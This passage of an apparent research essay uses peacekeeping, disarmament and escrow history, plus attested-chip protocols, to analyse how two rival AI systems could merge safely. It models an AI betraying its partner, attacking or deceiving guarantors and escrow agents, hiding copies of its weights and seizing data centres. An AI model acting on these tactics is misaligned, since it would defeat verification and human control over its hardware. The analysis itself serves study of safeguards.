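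On the evening of 6 April, someone shot down Habyarimana's plane, killing everyone aboard. The next morning Rwandan soldiers surrounded the Belgians guarding Prime Minister Agathe Uwilingiyimana, disarmed them, took them to an army camp and killed ten of them. Other soldiers found and shot the prime minister. By 12 April Belgium had decided to pull out, and it lobbied for the whole mission to leave. On 21 April, at its *3368th meeting* (1994), the UN Security Council cut UNAMIR to about 270. One delegate at the meeting called full withdrawal defeatist and damaging to the Council's credibility, but doubted that enforcement would work, and so found a reduced force reasonable. The Council reversed itself on 17 May and authorised about 5,500 troops, according to UN Peacekeeping, but governments took months to supply them.

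Officials' handling of information was a bigger problem than a lack of it. Dallaire warned of the plan against the Belgians 12 weeks before it was carried out, but headquarters did not pass his cable to the Council. Earlier, the mission's planners had apparently not known of a UN human rights report that discussed a possible genocide. Dallaire told the inquiry that he would have reconsidered the size of the force if he had read the report.

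Custody failed when the Council removed weapons recovery from the mandate. Protection and punishment failed mainly because outside governments lacked the will to act, which had also left the mission short of force. Capable soldiers were available, since Belgium, France, Italy and the United States had all mounted operations to evacuate foreigners within days of the crash.

### Were the agreements doomed?

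Several scholars blame Angola's return to war on the terms of the accords, which had no power-sharing and left the loser of the presidential election with little. Savimbi's later conduct counts against this explanation. The Lusaka Protocol of 1994 set out a new settlement, and the UN authorised up to 7,000 troops to support it. *Between War and Peace*, a report on the arms trade under that agreement, documents how both sides kept buying weapons. Human Rights Watch reports that Savimbi was formally offered a vice-presidency in March 1996 and rejected it that August. UNITA joined a unity government in 1997, but full-scale war resumed the next year and ended only in 2002, after government troops killed Savimbi.

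Researchers use "spoiler" for someone who sets out to wreck a peace process. *International Conflict Resolution After the Cold War* (National Academies, 2000) defines an inside spoiler as one who signs an agreement and then fails to meet key obligations, and gives Habyarimana as an example. It also distinguishes limited, greedy and total spoilers. Better terms may satisfy a limited spoiler, but no offer satisfies a total spoiler, who wants all the power. Walter herself accepted that a guarantee cannot end a war that the combatants prefer to continue.

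The extremists in Rwanda probably could not have been persuaded, and a stronger UNAMIR might not have saved the power-sharing agreement. But they had planned to drive out UNAMIR's best troops, which suggests that they saw the force as an obstacle. The United Nations inquiry concluded that 2,500 soldiers should have been able to stop or at least limit the massacres. That conclusion applies to a properly equipped force, and UNAMIR's soldiers were too poorly supplied to do this. On 8 April most units had only a day or two of drinking water, and ammunition was short.

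I would put it differently for Angola, where even 7,000 troops did not secure a lasting peace.

### Attacks on the guarantor

Britain's force in Zimbabwe had served as a trip wire, but after attackers killed ten Belgian soldiers in Rwanda, Belgium withdrew the rest of its contingent instead of reinforcing it. The attackers had predicted this, probably because the deaths of American and Pakistani peacekeepers in Somalia in 1993 had made governments wary of further losses.

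An AI that planned to betray its partner could also start with the guarantor. The payoff example can include this. Suppose B can attack the guarantor at a cost c, which includes any retaliation, and drive it away with probability d. Betrayal after such an attack stops paying only when

c + (1 − d)pL ≥ t − m.

If p is 0.8 and L is 50, an attack with an even chance of driving the guarantor away cuts B's expected punishment from 40 to 20. To deter the attack, the guarantor has to make sure B would lose at least 20 by attacking. It can increase that loss by arranging for others to step in automatically if it is attacked. It can also lower d by spreading its machines across sites that B cannot reach. It should not rely on the parties for its safety, as the observers in Angola did. An inspection program that runs on B's own servers would be just as exposed as they were.

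### Guarantors that can leave

The UN repeatedly threatened to withdraw from Rwanda to press Habyarimana into forming the transitional government. On 1 March 1994 the Secretary-General told Habyarimana's envoy that the UN mission, UNAMIR, could be gone within 15 days. The threat could work only on people who wanted the mission to stay. The UN inquiry concluded that the threat may have encouraged the extremists, because they wanted the mission to leave. In a merger, a guarantor that responds to B's cheating by withdrawing would likewise reward B and punish A.

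About 2,000 people took refuge with UNAMIR's Belgian troops at a technical school in Kigali, while militiamen and soldiers waited outside. The Belgians left on 11 April, some of them pretending that they were staying, and the attackers then killed many of those inside. The inquiry found evidence that some civilians had been in greater danger because they trusted the peacekeepers.

A would run the same risk if it handed over its keys because a guarantor had promised to stay. If B is certain to attack once the guarantor leaves, A needs to be at least 80 percent sure that the guarantor will stay if s is 40, and at least 96 percent sure if s is 48. A short vulnerable period would help, because Belgium took days to decide to withdraw and A might need protection for only an hour. But an automated guarantor could shut down within that hour because of a fault, an attack or an order from its owner.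 A could ask that the guarantor be unable to withdraw until C is secure or A has its keys back, but returning the keys would help only if B had not already taken the machines they control.

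## Nepal: weapons locked in containers under United Nations watch

In 2007 Nepal's Maoist rebels locked up their weapons but kept the keys. If the peace failed or the UN left, they could take the weapons back, so their safety did not depend on an outsider's promise to stay.

The Maoists had fought the government for ten years, in a war that killed more than 13,000 people. The two sides signed a peace accord on 21 November 2006 and settled the military details on 8 December in the *Agreement on the Monitoring of Arms and Armies* (2006), which is in the PA-X database of peace agreements. Neither army was to interfere while the country elected an assembly to write a constitution.

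### How the containers worked

The Maoist fighters moved into seven main camps and 21 smaller ones, where they remained under their own commanders. They put their weapons in shipping containers at the main camps, inside a fence. The agreement set these rules:

- The UN supplied a single lock for each container, and the Maoist camp commander held the key.
- A camera covered the storage area day and night, and UN staff in the camp watched the pictures.
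- A device on each door recorded every opening.
- Opening a door set off sirens in the UN's office and the commander's, unless someone had first switched off the alarm for an inspection.
- UN monitors inspected the containers without warning, with a Maoist representative present.

The guards could keep 30 guns at each main camp and 15 at each smaller one, or 525 in all.

The army had to store as many weapons as the Maoists did, under the same kind of lock, and it also kept its own key. UN News' *Completing registration of Nepal Army weapons, UN ends first phase of process* reports that the army stored 2,855 weapons, the same number as the Maoists and of equivalent types. The Maoists had registered 3,475. The 620 they did not store almost equals the guards' 525 guns plus the 96 that, according to Peace Accords Matrix's *Disarmament*, the Maoists kept outside the camps to protect their leaders.

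Both sides locked up the same number of weapons, but the Maoists sacrificed more. They were supposed to lock up everything except the guns for their guards, while the army kept the rest of its arsenal in its own armouries and went on guarding borders, banks and airports. The Maoists therefore had a greater need for a way to rearm quickly.

Complaints went to a committee of nine, with three members from each side and three from the UN, one of whom chaired it. The committee decided by consensus, so an accused side could block a ruling, as in Angola. In Nepal, however, it could not block the UN's report, because if the committee deadlocked, the head of the UN mission had the final say on what to report about each side's compliance.

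### Counting fighters and weapons

According to Peace Accords Matrix's *Verification/Monitoring Mechanism*, 32,250 people registered as Maoist fighters. UN staff then held interviews to exclude anyone who had joined after 25 May 2006 or had been under 18 on that date. The website raonline reproduces the results. The UN verified 19,602 fighters, 15,756 of them men and 3,846 women. It automatically disqualified another 8,640 who never came to their interviews. That left 4,008 people to discharge, including 2,973 whom the UN judged to have been under age. They did not leave the camps until February 2010.

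The Maoists had a reason to overstate their numbers, because only registered fighters could receive assistance or join the state's security forces. The UN could check for this by interviewing everyone the Maoists presented as a fighter. It had no similar way to check whether they were underreporting their weapons, which they also had a reason to do.

The Maoists had registered fewer than one weapon for every five verified fighters. They may simply have been short of guns, as the shotguns and home-made weapons in the containers suggest. But the mission worried that some weapons and fighters had stayed outside the camps, according to UN News' *UN in Nepal concerned at reports that Maoists retain arms*. It could neither confirm nor refute reports that the Maoists had bought arms, according to a statement on raonline. Oneindia (2007) quotes the head of the mission, Ian Martin, as saying in February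 2007 that the mission would never be able to tell whether the registered weapons were all the Maoists had.

### When reversible storage is enough

The UN did only one of the four jobs an outsider might do, which was verification. It never controlled the weapons, so it was not an escrow agent, although the containers resembled escrow. It had no troops to stop a commander who unlocked a container. The whole mission had 254 staff in November 2010, fewer than the 350 observers sent to Angola.

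At the UN Security Council's *6465th meeting* (2011), Martin's successor, Karin Landgren, called the monitoring "strikingly successful". She said violations had been the exception and credited the armies' self-discipline and the joint committee. The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the request of Nepal* (2010) is a little less reassuring. In the mission's last months the committee considered 15 alleged violations, and 11 were still under investigation when the report came out. The parties also had an unwritten "gentlemen's agreement", reportedly about the army's confinement to barracks, but had not told the UN what it covered, so the UN could hardly detect breaches of it.

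The Maoists also had less reason than UNITA to go back to war. They joined the interim government in 2007 and led the government after the 2008 election, whereas UNITA's leader came second in the vote. Angola's fighters had also stayed in camps under their own officers, close to their weapons. Nepal's experience suggests that alarms can help two sides that mostly prefer peace. It is weak evidence of how the containers would have worked against a side determined to fight.

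Whether such storage protects a party depends on timing. Suppose B opens its container and needs time a to win decisively. A learns of this after time w and needs a further time r to recover its own weapons. A can defend itself only if

w + r < a.

In Nepal, w could be seconds because of the sirens, and r was short because the fighters lived beside their containers. A decisive attack on camps across a mountainous country would have taken much longer.

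When the condition holds, a betrayed side in the earlier example might end up with 38 instead of 0, and a betrayer with 41 instead of 90. Both figures are close to the 40 that each side has when separate, so a betrayer gains little even if nobody punishes it. But neither side gets the 50 that a merger would bring, because they have not merged, just as Nepal still had two armies four years after the agreement.

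Reversible storage is therefore enough to get two sides through an election or a trial period, but it cannot protect them during the final step, when one army takes all the weapons. Also, if both sides can rearm in minutes, a faulty siren could start a race to the containers, which is one reason to have a committee that both sides trust investigate alarms.

### After the UN left

The Security Council ended the mission's mandate on 15 January 2011 at the government's request. Ten days earlier, the government and the Maoists still had not agreed on who would take over. The prime minister's office wanted monitoring of the army to end and the containers to go to the Special Committee, a body of Nepal's main parties, but the Maoists refused. Landgren told the Council that the weapons belonged to the parties and that the UN had no authority to dispose of them. The two sides agreed on new monitoring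 arrangements "at the last hour", she said in *Nepal*, a UN press release.

When the UN left Nepal, it stopped monitoring the weapons containers, but the Maoists still had the keys to theirs. The people sheltering with Belgian peacekeepers in Kigali had no similar way to protect themselves when the peacekeepers left.

The Maoists entered their vulnerable period later, with no outside guarantor. On 1 September 2011 they began handing the keys to the Special Committee, as The Hindu reported. Commanders at one of the seven main camps held out at first because they had received no formal order, according to myRepublica's *Keys handed over in six cantonments*. MyRepublica's *Baidya demands 'suicidal' keys handover scrapped* reported that a hardline faction of the party called the decision "suicidal". By then, however, the Maoist leader Baburam Bhattarai was prime minister and chaired the committee,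 which probably made the risk easier for the party to accept.

In April 2012 the army took over the camps and more than 3,000 stored weapons, The Hindu reported. myRepublica's *Nepal Army takes charge of cantonments* adds that security there was deteriorating and the Maoist chain of command had broken down.

About half of the verified fighters chose to join the army, their former enemy, but most of those later changed their minds. A deal in November 2011 had set aside 6,500 places for them, and 9,705 asked to join, according to the Observer Research Foundation's *Integration of Maoist combatants in Nepal* (2012). By 19 April 2012 only 3,129 still chose the army, about 16 percent of those the UN had verified. More than 7,000 had already retired with cash payments. Peace Accords Matrix attributes the growing preference for retirement to anger at the disrespectful process and at the army's control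 of the camps.

The original agreement contributed to the delay because it contained no release condition. It left the terms on which fighters would join the security forces to a later agreement, which the parties took almost five years to reach. Two AIs that locked up their assets before agreeing when to release them could face a similar delay.

### Northern Ireland: weapons nobody could take back

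The Irish Republican Army (IRA), which had fought to end British rule in Northern Ireland, first tried something close to Nepal's scheme. In June 2000 it let the former Finnish president Martti Ahtisaari and the South African politician Cyril Ramaphosa inspect several of its arms dumps. In *Report on the First Inspection of IRA Weapons Dumps* (Ahtisaari and Ramaphosa 2000), the two men said they had made sure they would detect any use of the weapons. Eleven months later they found that nobody had tampered with the dumps (Ahtisaari and Ramaphosa 2001). David Trimble, who led the largest unionist party, accepted this as a way to build confidence but not as a permanent solution, according to The Irish Times' *Inspections of dumps are not final answer, says Trimble*.

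The Independent International Commission on Decommissioning (IICD), whose three members came from Canada, Finland and the United States, handled the permanent step. The law required them to see that the weapons became permanently unusable or inaccessible. In September 2005 they announced that the IRA had put all its arms beyond use. The Irish Times' *IICD report* sets out their evidence. Their inventory was consistent with estimates from the British and Irish security forces, and a Protestant and a Catholic clergyman had also watched the decommissioning.

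The public saw none of this. CAIN's *Transcript of Press Conference* (2005) records that the commission's chairman, General John de Chastelain, refused to describe the method or give any numbers. The IRA had ruled out photographs. De Chastelain said that without confidentiality there would probably have been no decommissioning, because the IRA would not accept anything that looked like surrender. He believed its assurance that it had kept nothing, but admitted that he could not know for certain, and the security forces' estimates were only ranges.

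Within months, security sources in Northern Ireland told the commission that some IRA members had kept handguns and other arms, but the Irish police had no such intelligence. According to The Irish Times' *Report of the Independent International Commission on Decommissioning*, the commission asked the IRA's representative about this. The IRA's leaders then questioned their commanders, who said they had handed over everything. The commission stood by its finding, although the new assurance came from the IRA itself. The Irish Times' *De Chastelain disagrees with IMC on republican weapons* reports that a second watchdog, the Independent Monitoring Commission, called the reports of retained arms credible.

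The second watchdog, the Independent Monitoring Commission (2006), nevertheless thought the missing weapons mattered little. It concluded that local members had kept them against orders, that they were few compared with what the IRA had given up, and that the IRA could not resume its campaign without a long build-up.

De Chastelain had said in 2005 that the inventory would eventually become available. But when the commission finished its work, it withheld the list even from the two governments, saying that publication might encourage attacks on groups that had disarmed. The British minister Owen Paterson announced in a July 2011 *Written Ministerial Statement* that the US State Department would keep the records.

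Inspectors in Nepal could recount the stored guns at any time, so they could correct an early mistake. Once the IRA's weapons were gone, nobody could recount them, and the quality of the evidence depended on what the commission had recorded and would share. An irreversible deposit therefore needs a more trusted verifier or more witnesses.

### Copies and chips

An AI system consists largely of its weights, the numbers set during training, which are stored as files that can be copied. If B locks its weights in a container with a camera and a siren, A knows where one copy is but learns nothing about any others. If B deleted that copy in front of witnesses, A would still learn nothing about any others.

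Martin and de Chastelain had the same difficulty with guns, but a side that hides 5 percent of its rifles keeps only about 5 percent of its rifle power, which is why the Independent Monitoring Commission could tolerate a few missing handguns. Hidden weights are a more serious problem because a single copy preserves the whole system.

The copy still needs hardware to run on, and an outsider can count chips and power supplies, so they are a better thing to deposit. In a scheme modelled on Nepal's, A and B would each switch off and seal the same number of equivalent chips and keep their own keys. The outsider's sensors would raise an alarm if anyone restored the power. The outsider could compare each side's declared chips with manufacturers' sales records, much as the IICD compared the IRA's arms with intelligence estimates. It could also measure how much electricity each site uses. Chips that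 report what they run would provide another check.

All this would limit how much computing power B could hide, but B could still keep one copy on a few rented machines, which might be enough to steal A's keys. Destroying chips in front of witnesses would be harder to fake than deleting weights, but it would waste resources that the merged system is supposed to use.

Timing would also be tighter than in Nepal. If B needs an hour to seize A's data centres and A needs two hours to restart its sealed machines, even an instant alarm would come too late. A would have to keep enough machines running to hold B off in the meantime, as the Maoists kept 525 guns for their guards. B would want the same allowance, and each side's guard machines would have to be too weak to attack the other successfully.

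## The Algiers Accords of 1981: a neutral state and a bank as escrow agents

In January 1981 Algeria acted as an escrow agent between the United States and Iran. Its central bank took charge of almost $8 billion of Iran's assets until 52 American hostages had left Tehran, whereas the UN in Nepal only monitored weapons and never held them. Algeria could not force either country to comply, yet they completed the exchange the day after they agreed to it.

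Iranian demonstrators seized the American embassy on 4 November 1979. Ten days later Iran announced it would withdraw its money from American banks, and President Jimmy Carter froze the money the same day. The US Department of Justice put the total at nearly $6 billion, though later estimates were much higher. A military attempt to rescue the hostages failed in 1980. Iran refused to deal with Carter's government until that September, and even then the two countries never negotiated directly, according to ADST's *The Iran Hostage Crisis* (2022).

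Neither side would go first, because the United States could keep the money frozen after Iran freed the hostages, and Iran could keep the hostages and ask for more after the United States paid. A commentator on Tehran radio complained that the Americans were offering only the president's signature as a guarantee, and said Iran would not accept Carter's or that of Ronald Reagan, who was due to succeed him on 20 January. Time's *Hostage Breakthrough* describes Iran's demand that the United States immediately transfer about $2.2 billion in gold and securities to a third party that Iran trusted. Computer scientists have since proved that two parties who distrust each other cannot, in general, guarantee a fair exchange without a trusted third party.

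### The terms of the exchange

The Christian Science Monitor's *Why Algeria was apt choice as intermediary on hostages* explained that Algeria's revolutionary past gave it standing in Iran, while its main oil customers were in the United States and Europe. Algeria published the terms as its own declaration, and the United States and Iran each notified Algeria that they accepted them. Iran's chief negotiator, Behzad Nabavi, could therefore tell Iranians that their government would sign nothing with the United States.

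The Government of Algeria's *Declaration of the Government of the Democratic and Popular Republic of Algeria* (1981) and the agreements attached to it set out four steps:

1. The United States moves Iran's gold, securities and deposits to the Bank of England, which holds them in the name of Algeria's central bank.
2. Once the Bank of England has received $7.955 billion, including 1,632,917.779 ounces of gold, Algeria's central bank notifies both governments. Iran must then let the hostages leave immediately.
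3. Algeria's government certifies that all 52 people on a list supplied by the United States have safely left Iran.
4. Algeria's central bank instructs the Bank of England to pay out.

Until Algeria issued the certificate, either side could withdraw on 72 hours' notice. If the hostages had not left by then, the assets would go back to the United States. But if the United States gave notice and Algeria issued the certificate within the 72 hours, Iran would still get its money. The Americans therefore could not wait until the hostages were boarding their plane and then cancel the payment.

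Iran was to receive $2.870 billion at once, or 36 percent of the total. The Bank of England was to send $3.667 billion to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to repay loans that groups of banks had made to Iran. The other $1.418 billion would stay in escrow to cover other bank debts and disputed amounts.

### Two days of trouble over documents

The Americans began moving the assets on Friday 16 January, before the agreement was final. Time magazine reported that officials in Manhattan relabelled about 4,000 gold bars as the property of the Bank of England. In London, the same amount of British gold was relabelled as American, ready to pass to Iran, so no gold had to cross the Atlantic.

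The Congressional Research Service's *The Iran Hostage Crisis* (1981) reconstructs the next few days from unverified press reports. At about 4 a.m. Washington time on Monday 19 January, US Deputy Secretary of State Warren Christopher signed the agreement in Algiers. Carter then announced that the United States would release the assets after Iran released the hostages. Nabavi said that Iran would release the hostages after the assets had reached a third country. Both statements were correct because the escrow split the payment into two steps, with the assets deposited before the hostages were freed and released afterwards.

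By about 10 a.m. the Bank of England needed a document in which Iran's central bank approved the escrow arrangement, but the document was either missing or unsigned. That afternoon Nabavi objected to an 11-page appendix, which he said American banks had added at the last minute to make Iran give up its claims to any assets beyond the $8 billion. One of the American banks replied that Iran's representatives in London had already accepted the appendix. They may have done so without the negotiators in Tehran ever having read it. Algerian diplomats eventually persuaded Nabavi's team that the appendix was neither new nor harmful.

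Algeria announced at 7 a.m. on Tuesday that all the money was in the correct accounts. The plane carrying the hostages took off from Tehran between 12:19 and 12:28 p.m., depending on the report, minutes after Reagan took the oath of office. It left Iranian airspace at about 2 p.m., about seven hours after Algeria's announcement, so the 72-hour notice period would have given Iran ample time to deliver the hostages even if the Americans had tried to withdraw.

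### Why Algeria did not need force

Algeria's certificate depended on an event that many people could see. Algeria had sent the planes, its doctors had examined the hostages, and its ambassador was at the airport. Foreign reporters and Turkish radio followed the flight. If Algeria had issued a false certificate, the Americans would have known within hours.

Custody also removed most of the reward for cheating. If Iran had kept the hostages after the Americans paid into the escrow account, the money would have gone back and Iran would have been roughly where it started. In the payoff example's numbers, t would have been 40 and m 50, so Iran would have done worse by cheating than by keeping the deal, even if nobody punished it. Once the hostages had left, the United States could not gain by cheating either, because it no longer controlled the money.

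A full refund also raises the risk of betrayal that a side can accept. If a betrayed side lost only a little from the delay, so that v was 39 and s was 40, the highest risk it could accept would rise from 20 percent to 91 percent. The main remaining danger is that the escrow agent fails or steals.

Algeria had good reason to be honest, since it would have lost either its standing in Iran or the goodwill of its customers by cheating. Time wrote that Iran was likely to trust the Bank of England, which had protested loudly when Carter froze the money. Both sides also needed Algeria and the Bank of England to keep their reputations, because $1.418 billion was to stay in London under Algerian instructions while Iran and the banks argued over debts. This may explain why Nabavi blamed American banks for the appendix rather than the Algerians who had delivered it.

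The two sides negotiated under considerable coercion, although none of it came from Algeria. The United States had frozen Iran's assets and imposed a trade embargo, and Iran needed cash for its war with Iraq. Nabavi urged Iran's parliament to finish the deal, arguing that Reagan would raise new points and prolong the talks by three or four months. An escrow agent could solve the problem of who went first only because both sides by then wanted the exchange.

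### The account that Iran stopped refilling

The exchange left many commercial disputes unsettled. Some 380 American companies had sued Iran in American courts for about $3 billion. The United States agreed to end those lawsuits and send the claims to a new arbitration court in The Hague, the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal. Each government appointed three of the tribunal's nine members, and those six chose the other three.

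The companies needed to know that Iran would pay if it lost, so Iran put up what amounted to a bond. Half of the money released from Iran's deposits at banks inside the United States would go into a security account until the account held $1 billion. If payments to successful claimants took the balance below $500 million, Iran had to restore it to that level. This duty lasted until the tribunal's president certified that Iran had paid every award against it, and Iran would then receive whatever remained. Iran itself had proposed both figures in a message of 21 December 1980.

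The two sides were supposed to arrange the account within 30 days, but took until 17 August 1981. A Dutch bank held the money, again in the name of Algeria's central bank. An agreement in the Dutch treaty series, Tractatenblad (1981), gave the banks that ran the account immunity from legal proceedings over that work.

The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Decision No. DEC 130-A28-FT* (2000) describes the account's later history. The balance often fell below the required $500 million, and for many years Iran topped it up, partly with interest the account had earned. On 5 November 1992 several large awards reduced the balance to $253.6 million. This time Iran did not restore it to $500 million, and in September 1993 the United States took the matter to the tribunal.

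Iran argued that the account already held more than enough. It estimated that the two remaining private claims were worth no more than $62 million before interest. The United States replied that the agreement required $500 million, whatever the remaining claims were worth, and that the United States also had a large counterclaim. In December 2000 the tribunal found that Iran had been in breach for eight years. But it declined to order Iran to pay, saying it expected both countries to meet their obligations. It also refused to let the United States pay money it owed Iran into the account instead. Iran had promised at the hearing to add money if an award ever required it.

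The account still did much of what it was meant to do. According to Iran, it had paid every award immediately and in full, including those made after 1992. The money already deposited could pay claimants without Iran's further cooperation, but refilling the account required Iran to act each time. By 1992, Iran had long since recovered the assets it had wanted in 1981. A party that relies on a bond should therefore insist on the full amount at the start. The required balance could then fall as claims are settled, which would also have met Iran's complaint. The tribunal noted that the two countries could have agreed to a shrinking guarantee but had not.

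The United States was also slow to hand over money. After the New York Fed repaid the loans, some of the $3.667 billion was left over, partly because Iran had already paid some of the lenders directly. The balance had reached $485 million by March 1986, according to the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Interlocutory Award* (1986). The United States argued that the tribunal had no jurisdiction and that the two governments should negotiate over the money. The tribunal disagreed and held that the United States could not keep Iranian funds not needed for the agreed purposes. In May 1987 the United States returned $454 million, a week after the tribunal ordered it to, according to an Iranian news agency report in the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987).

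### Could an escrow agent hold an AI?

Money suits escrow because it is worth the same to whoever holds it and cannot act on its own. Iran and the United States could agree on the contents of the account down to a thousandth of an ounce of gold, and when the United States kept too much, it could correct the error by paying later. Control of A's data centres may be worth far more to B than to anyone else, because taking them also removes a rival. An escrow agent that wrongly gave B control could not make up for the mistake with a later payment.

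A deposited AI might also influence the escrow agent. It can do nothing as a stored file, but the escrow agent would have to run it to test it. The AI could then offer the escrow agent a bribe, mislead it or exploit a flaw in its computers. Cryptographic keys are safer to hold because they are inert, although the escrow agent would need to know that the depositor had kept no copy.

The release condition is a bigger difficulty because nobody can see whether C has the agreed goals, whereas anyone at Tehran airport could see a plane leave. That question is more like the disputes over Iran's debts, which took the tribunal years to settle even though they concerned sums of money and written terms.

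A and B could make the condition easier to check by first studying C's program for as long as they liked, while each still controlled its own machines. Once both were satisfied, they would give the escrow agent a digital fingerprint of the program, as the Americans had given Algeria a list of names. The agent would then have to certify only that a program with that fingerprint was running at every agreed site. If A and B had misjudged C's goals, however, the agent would still hand everything to the wrong system.

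They could also copy the notice period. If C needed an hour to take over, a rule requiring three hours' notice would prevent either side from cancelling halfway through. A refund would be harder to copy, since returned keys would be of little use once B had taken the machines they control.

The escrow agent would also need somewhere safe to keep the keys. Neither Iran nor the United States was going to raid the Bank of England, so the Bank could protect the gold without an army of its own. B might attack an escrow agent, as it might attack a guarantor, and a reputation like Algeria's would not stop it.

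## Trusted hardware as escrow agent: programs sealed inside attested chips

The Bank of England could have taken Iran's gold, and both countries relied on its having good reasons not to. An escrow program in a sealed chip is supposed to ensure that nobody can take what it holds. A and B would give their keys to a program that both had read, running in a trusted execution environment that is sealed off even from the machine's owner. Google, Microsoft and Amazon already rent out machines of this kind, though nobody has used one to merge rival AI systems.

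### How a chip proves what it is running

When a program starts in the sealed part of a chip, the chip computes a hash of it, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program. To check the program from a distance, A sends the chip a random number n that it has just chosen. The chip replies with a signature, which Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write in essence as

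σ = Sign(K; Hash(program), n),

where K is a secret key that stays inside the chip. A uses the matching public key to confirm that the signature covers the fingerprint it expected and the number it sent. Because n is new each time, B cannot swap the program and then replay an old signature.

All this depends on K belonging to a genuine chip. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, traced how that works on NVIDIA's H100, a chip for running AI models:

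1. The factory burns a unique secret key into the chip's fuses, and NVIDIA issues a certificate for it.
2. When the chip starts, it combines a fused secret with measurements of its own firmware, the low-level software that controls it. The result is a second key, which signs attestations.
3. The checker follows a chain of five certificates from the chip up to NVIDIA's root certificate, and asks an NVIDIA service whether any of them has been revoked.
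4. The checker then requests a signed report with 64 measurements of the firmware and settings, and compares them with reference values that NVIDIA supplies. A single mismatch means failure.

To do this, the H100 has to work with a sealed virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor, which has its own attestation, so A depends on two manufacturers.

A valid signature proves that genuine hardware loaded a particular program. It does not prove that the program is free of mistakes, that the data it receives is true, or that a successor AI whose fingerprint the program checks has the right goals. It also does not prove that the chip will keep running, since whoever controls the machine can switch it off. The hardware may also expose some data. Gu and colleagues found that the H100 system encrypted the contents of certain commands but left most of the accompanying data readable. An attacker might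 reorder, repeat or drop commands by changing that data. They reported this to NVIDIA.

### Holding two sets of keys

To use such a chip for a merger, A and B would agree on the source code of an escrow program and work out its fingerprint. Once started, the program would create an encryption key pair inside the chip and include the public key in its attestation. A and B would each check the attestation, then encrypt their data-centre keys so that only this program could read them. The program would send the keys to the merged system, C, once it had both sets and machines at every agreed site had attested that they were running C. If the deadline passed first, it would return the keys.

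B could keep a copy of whatever it deposited. To guard against this, the program could create new keys itself, and A and B could change their locks to accept only those. A would then need evidence that B had really changed its locks, perhaps from attested controllers in B's data centres. If A changed its locks and B did not, the program could give A the new keys to A's own locks.

The harder problem is that the machine's owner can stop an exchange halfway by intercepting messages. *Your Trust, Your Terms* (2024), a paper on transfers between blockchains, points out that sealed chips help less with fair exchange than with other problems, because stopping halfway is the usual way to cheat. If the escrow program runs in B's building, B can let through the message that opens A's data centres and block the one that opens its own.

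In 2017, Pass, Shi and Tramèr proved in *Formal Abstractions for Attested Execution Secure Processors* that this difficulty is fundamental. If only one party has a sealed chip, no protocol can guarantee in general that either both parties get the result or neither does, even if the chip has a tamper-proof clock. A protocol can guarantee this if both parties have sealed chips with such clocks, but the honest party may get its result late. Choudhuri, Green and colleagues explained the same year in *Fairness in an Unfair World* that a cheater who gets the result at time T can keep the other side waiting until 2T, and that the cheater chooses T. The delay could be minutes or hours, so it could outlast A's vulnerable period, which is one hour in the example.

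Choudhuri and colleagues replaced the clock with a public noticeboard whose entries nobody can erase, such as a blockchain. Each side picks a secret random number. The two sides jointly compute the result in encrypted form, then tell each other their numbers. Each side's chip decrypts the result only when given proof that both numbers are on the board. If B posts them to get the result, A can read them there and use them to decrypt it too. If B quits before revealing its number, A refuses to reveal its own, and neither side can decrypt the result.

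For a merger, the encrypted result would be the two sets of keys, with a copy at each site. B could no longer open A's data centres while keeping its own closed, if A had a connection to the board that B could not cut. B could still refuse to start, or cut the power to its own machines.

### An inventor who dares not show the idea

*NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the value of sealed hardware to two parties who distrust each other, using the example of an inventor who needs an investor. The investor won't pay for an idea without seeing it, but has no need to pay after seeing it. The inventor expects this and so doesn't reveal the idea.

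In the model, an idea is worth ω with investment and αω if the inventor develops it alone, where α is at most 1. Suppose ω is $100 million and α is 0.4. Once the inventor reveals everything, the investor can pay a price of P million dollars and keep $(100 − P) million, or take the idea without paying and keep the full $100 million. The investor does better by not paying whenever P is above zero, so the inventor stays silent and develops the idea alone for $40 million.

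With the hardware, each side sends an AI agent into a sealed environment. The inventor's agent shows the whole idea to the investor's agent, which has a spending limit. If they agree on a price, the program releases the idea to the investor and the money to the inventor. If either withdraws, the program deletes the session, including everything the investor's agent learned, whereas a human investor could not promise to forget the idea.

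By assumption, each agent in the model gets half the gain from cooperating. That gain is 60, so the price is 40 + 30 = 70, or in general (1 + α)ω/2.

| Outcome, in $ millions | Inventor | Investor |
|---|---|---|
| The inventor reveals the idea unprotected and the investor takes it | 0 | 100 |
| The inventor reveals nothing | 40 | 0 |
| The agents make a deal inside the hardware | 70 | 30 |

The inventor's position resembles A's. Cooperation is better than staying apart, but a betrayed party ends up with nothing.

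The closest use in a merger is inspection. A has good reason to hide its program from B, because B might find weaknesses to exploit. In a sealed environment, B's agent could read all of A's program, look for signs of a planned betrayal, and send out only a yes or no. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025), by researchers at Google, similarly proposes using a capable AI model as a trusted third party, with strict limits on its inputs and outputs and no memory.

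Those limits matter because the hardware does not control what the model reveals. Duddu and He warn that a model's answers can still leak what it has read, even when it runs in a sealed chip. In their prototype, they trained the model to avoid repeating secrets and added a monitor that rewrites answers containing them. A one-word answer leaves less room for leaks than a paragraph. The inspection also would not reveal a copy of A hidden elsewhere.

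### How much the hardware can protect

Sealed chips sometimes fail, so Stephenson and colleagues suggest splitting the secret among several cloud providers so that k of them would have to conspire to steal it. Each conspirator would get ω/k if they escaped detection. If the chance of detection is D and a provider that is caught loses F, theft does not pay as long as

(1 − D)ω/k ≤ DF, or ω ≤ kDF/(1 − D).

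In a rough estimate, they assume five providers, any three of which can reconstruct the secret. A single breach has a 0.5 percent chance of detection, but the chance grows quickly with the number of conspirators, to 4.4 percent for three. They estimate F from a forecast of $15 billion in annual revenue for the whole industry, a 25 percent profit margin and a 10 percent discount rate. That makes the business worth $37.5 billion, or $7.5 billion per provider. The most valuable secret this arrangement can protect is then worth about $1 billion.

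The paper calls these assumptions somewhat ad hoc, and the result is very sensitive to them. If working together did not make the conspirators easier to detect, the limit would fall to about $340 million. If a single breach had a 10 percent chance of detection, it would rise to about $36 billion. Requiring all five providers to conspire would raise the original figure to about $5 billion, but then the secret would be permanently locked if any one provider failed.

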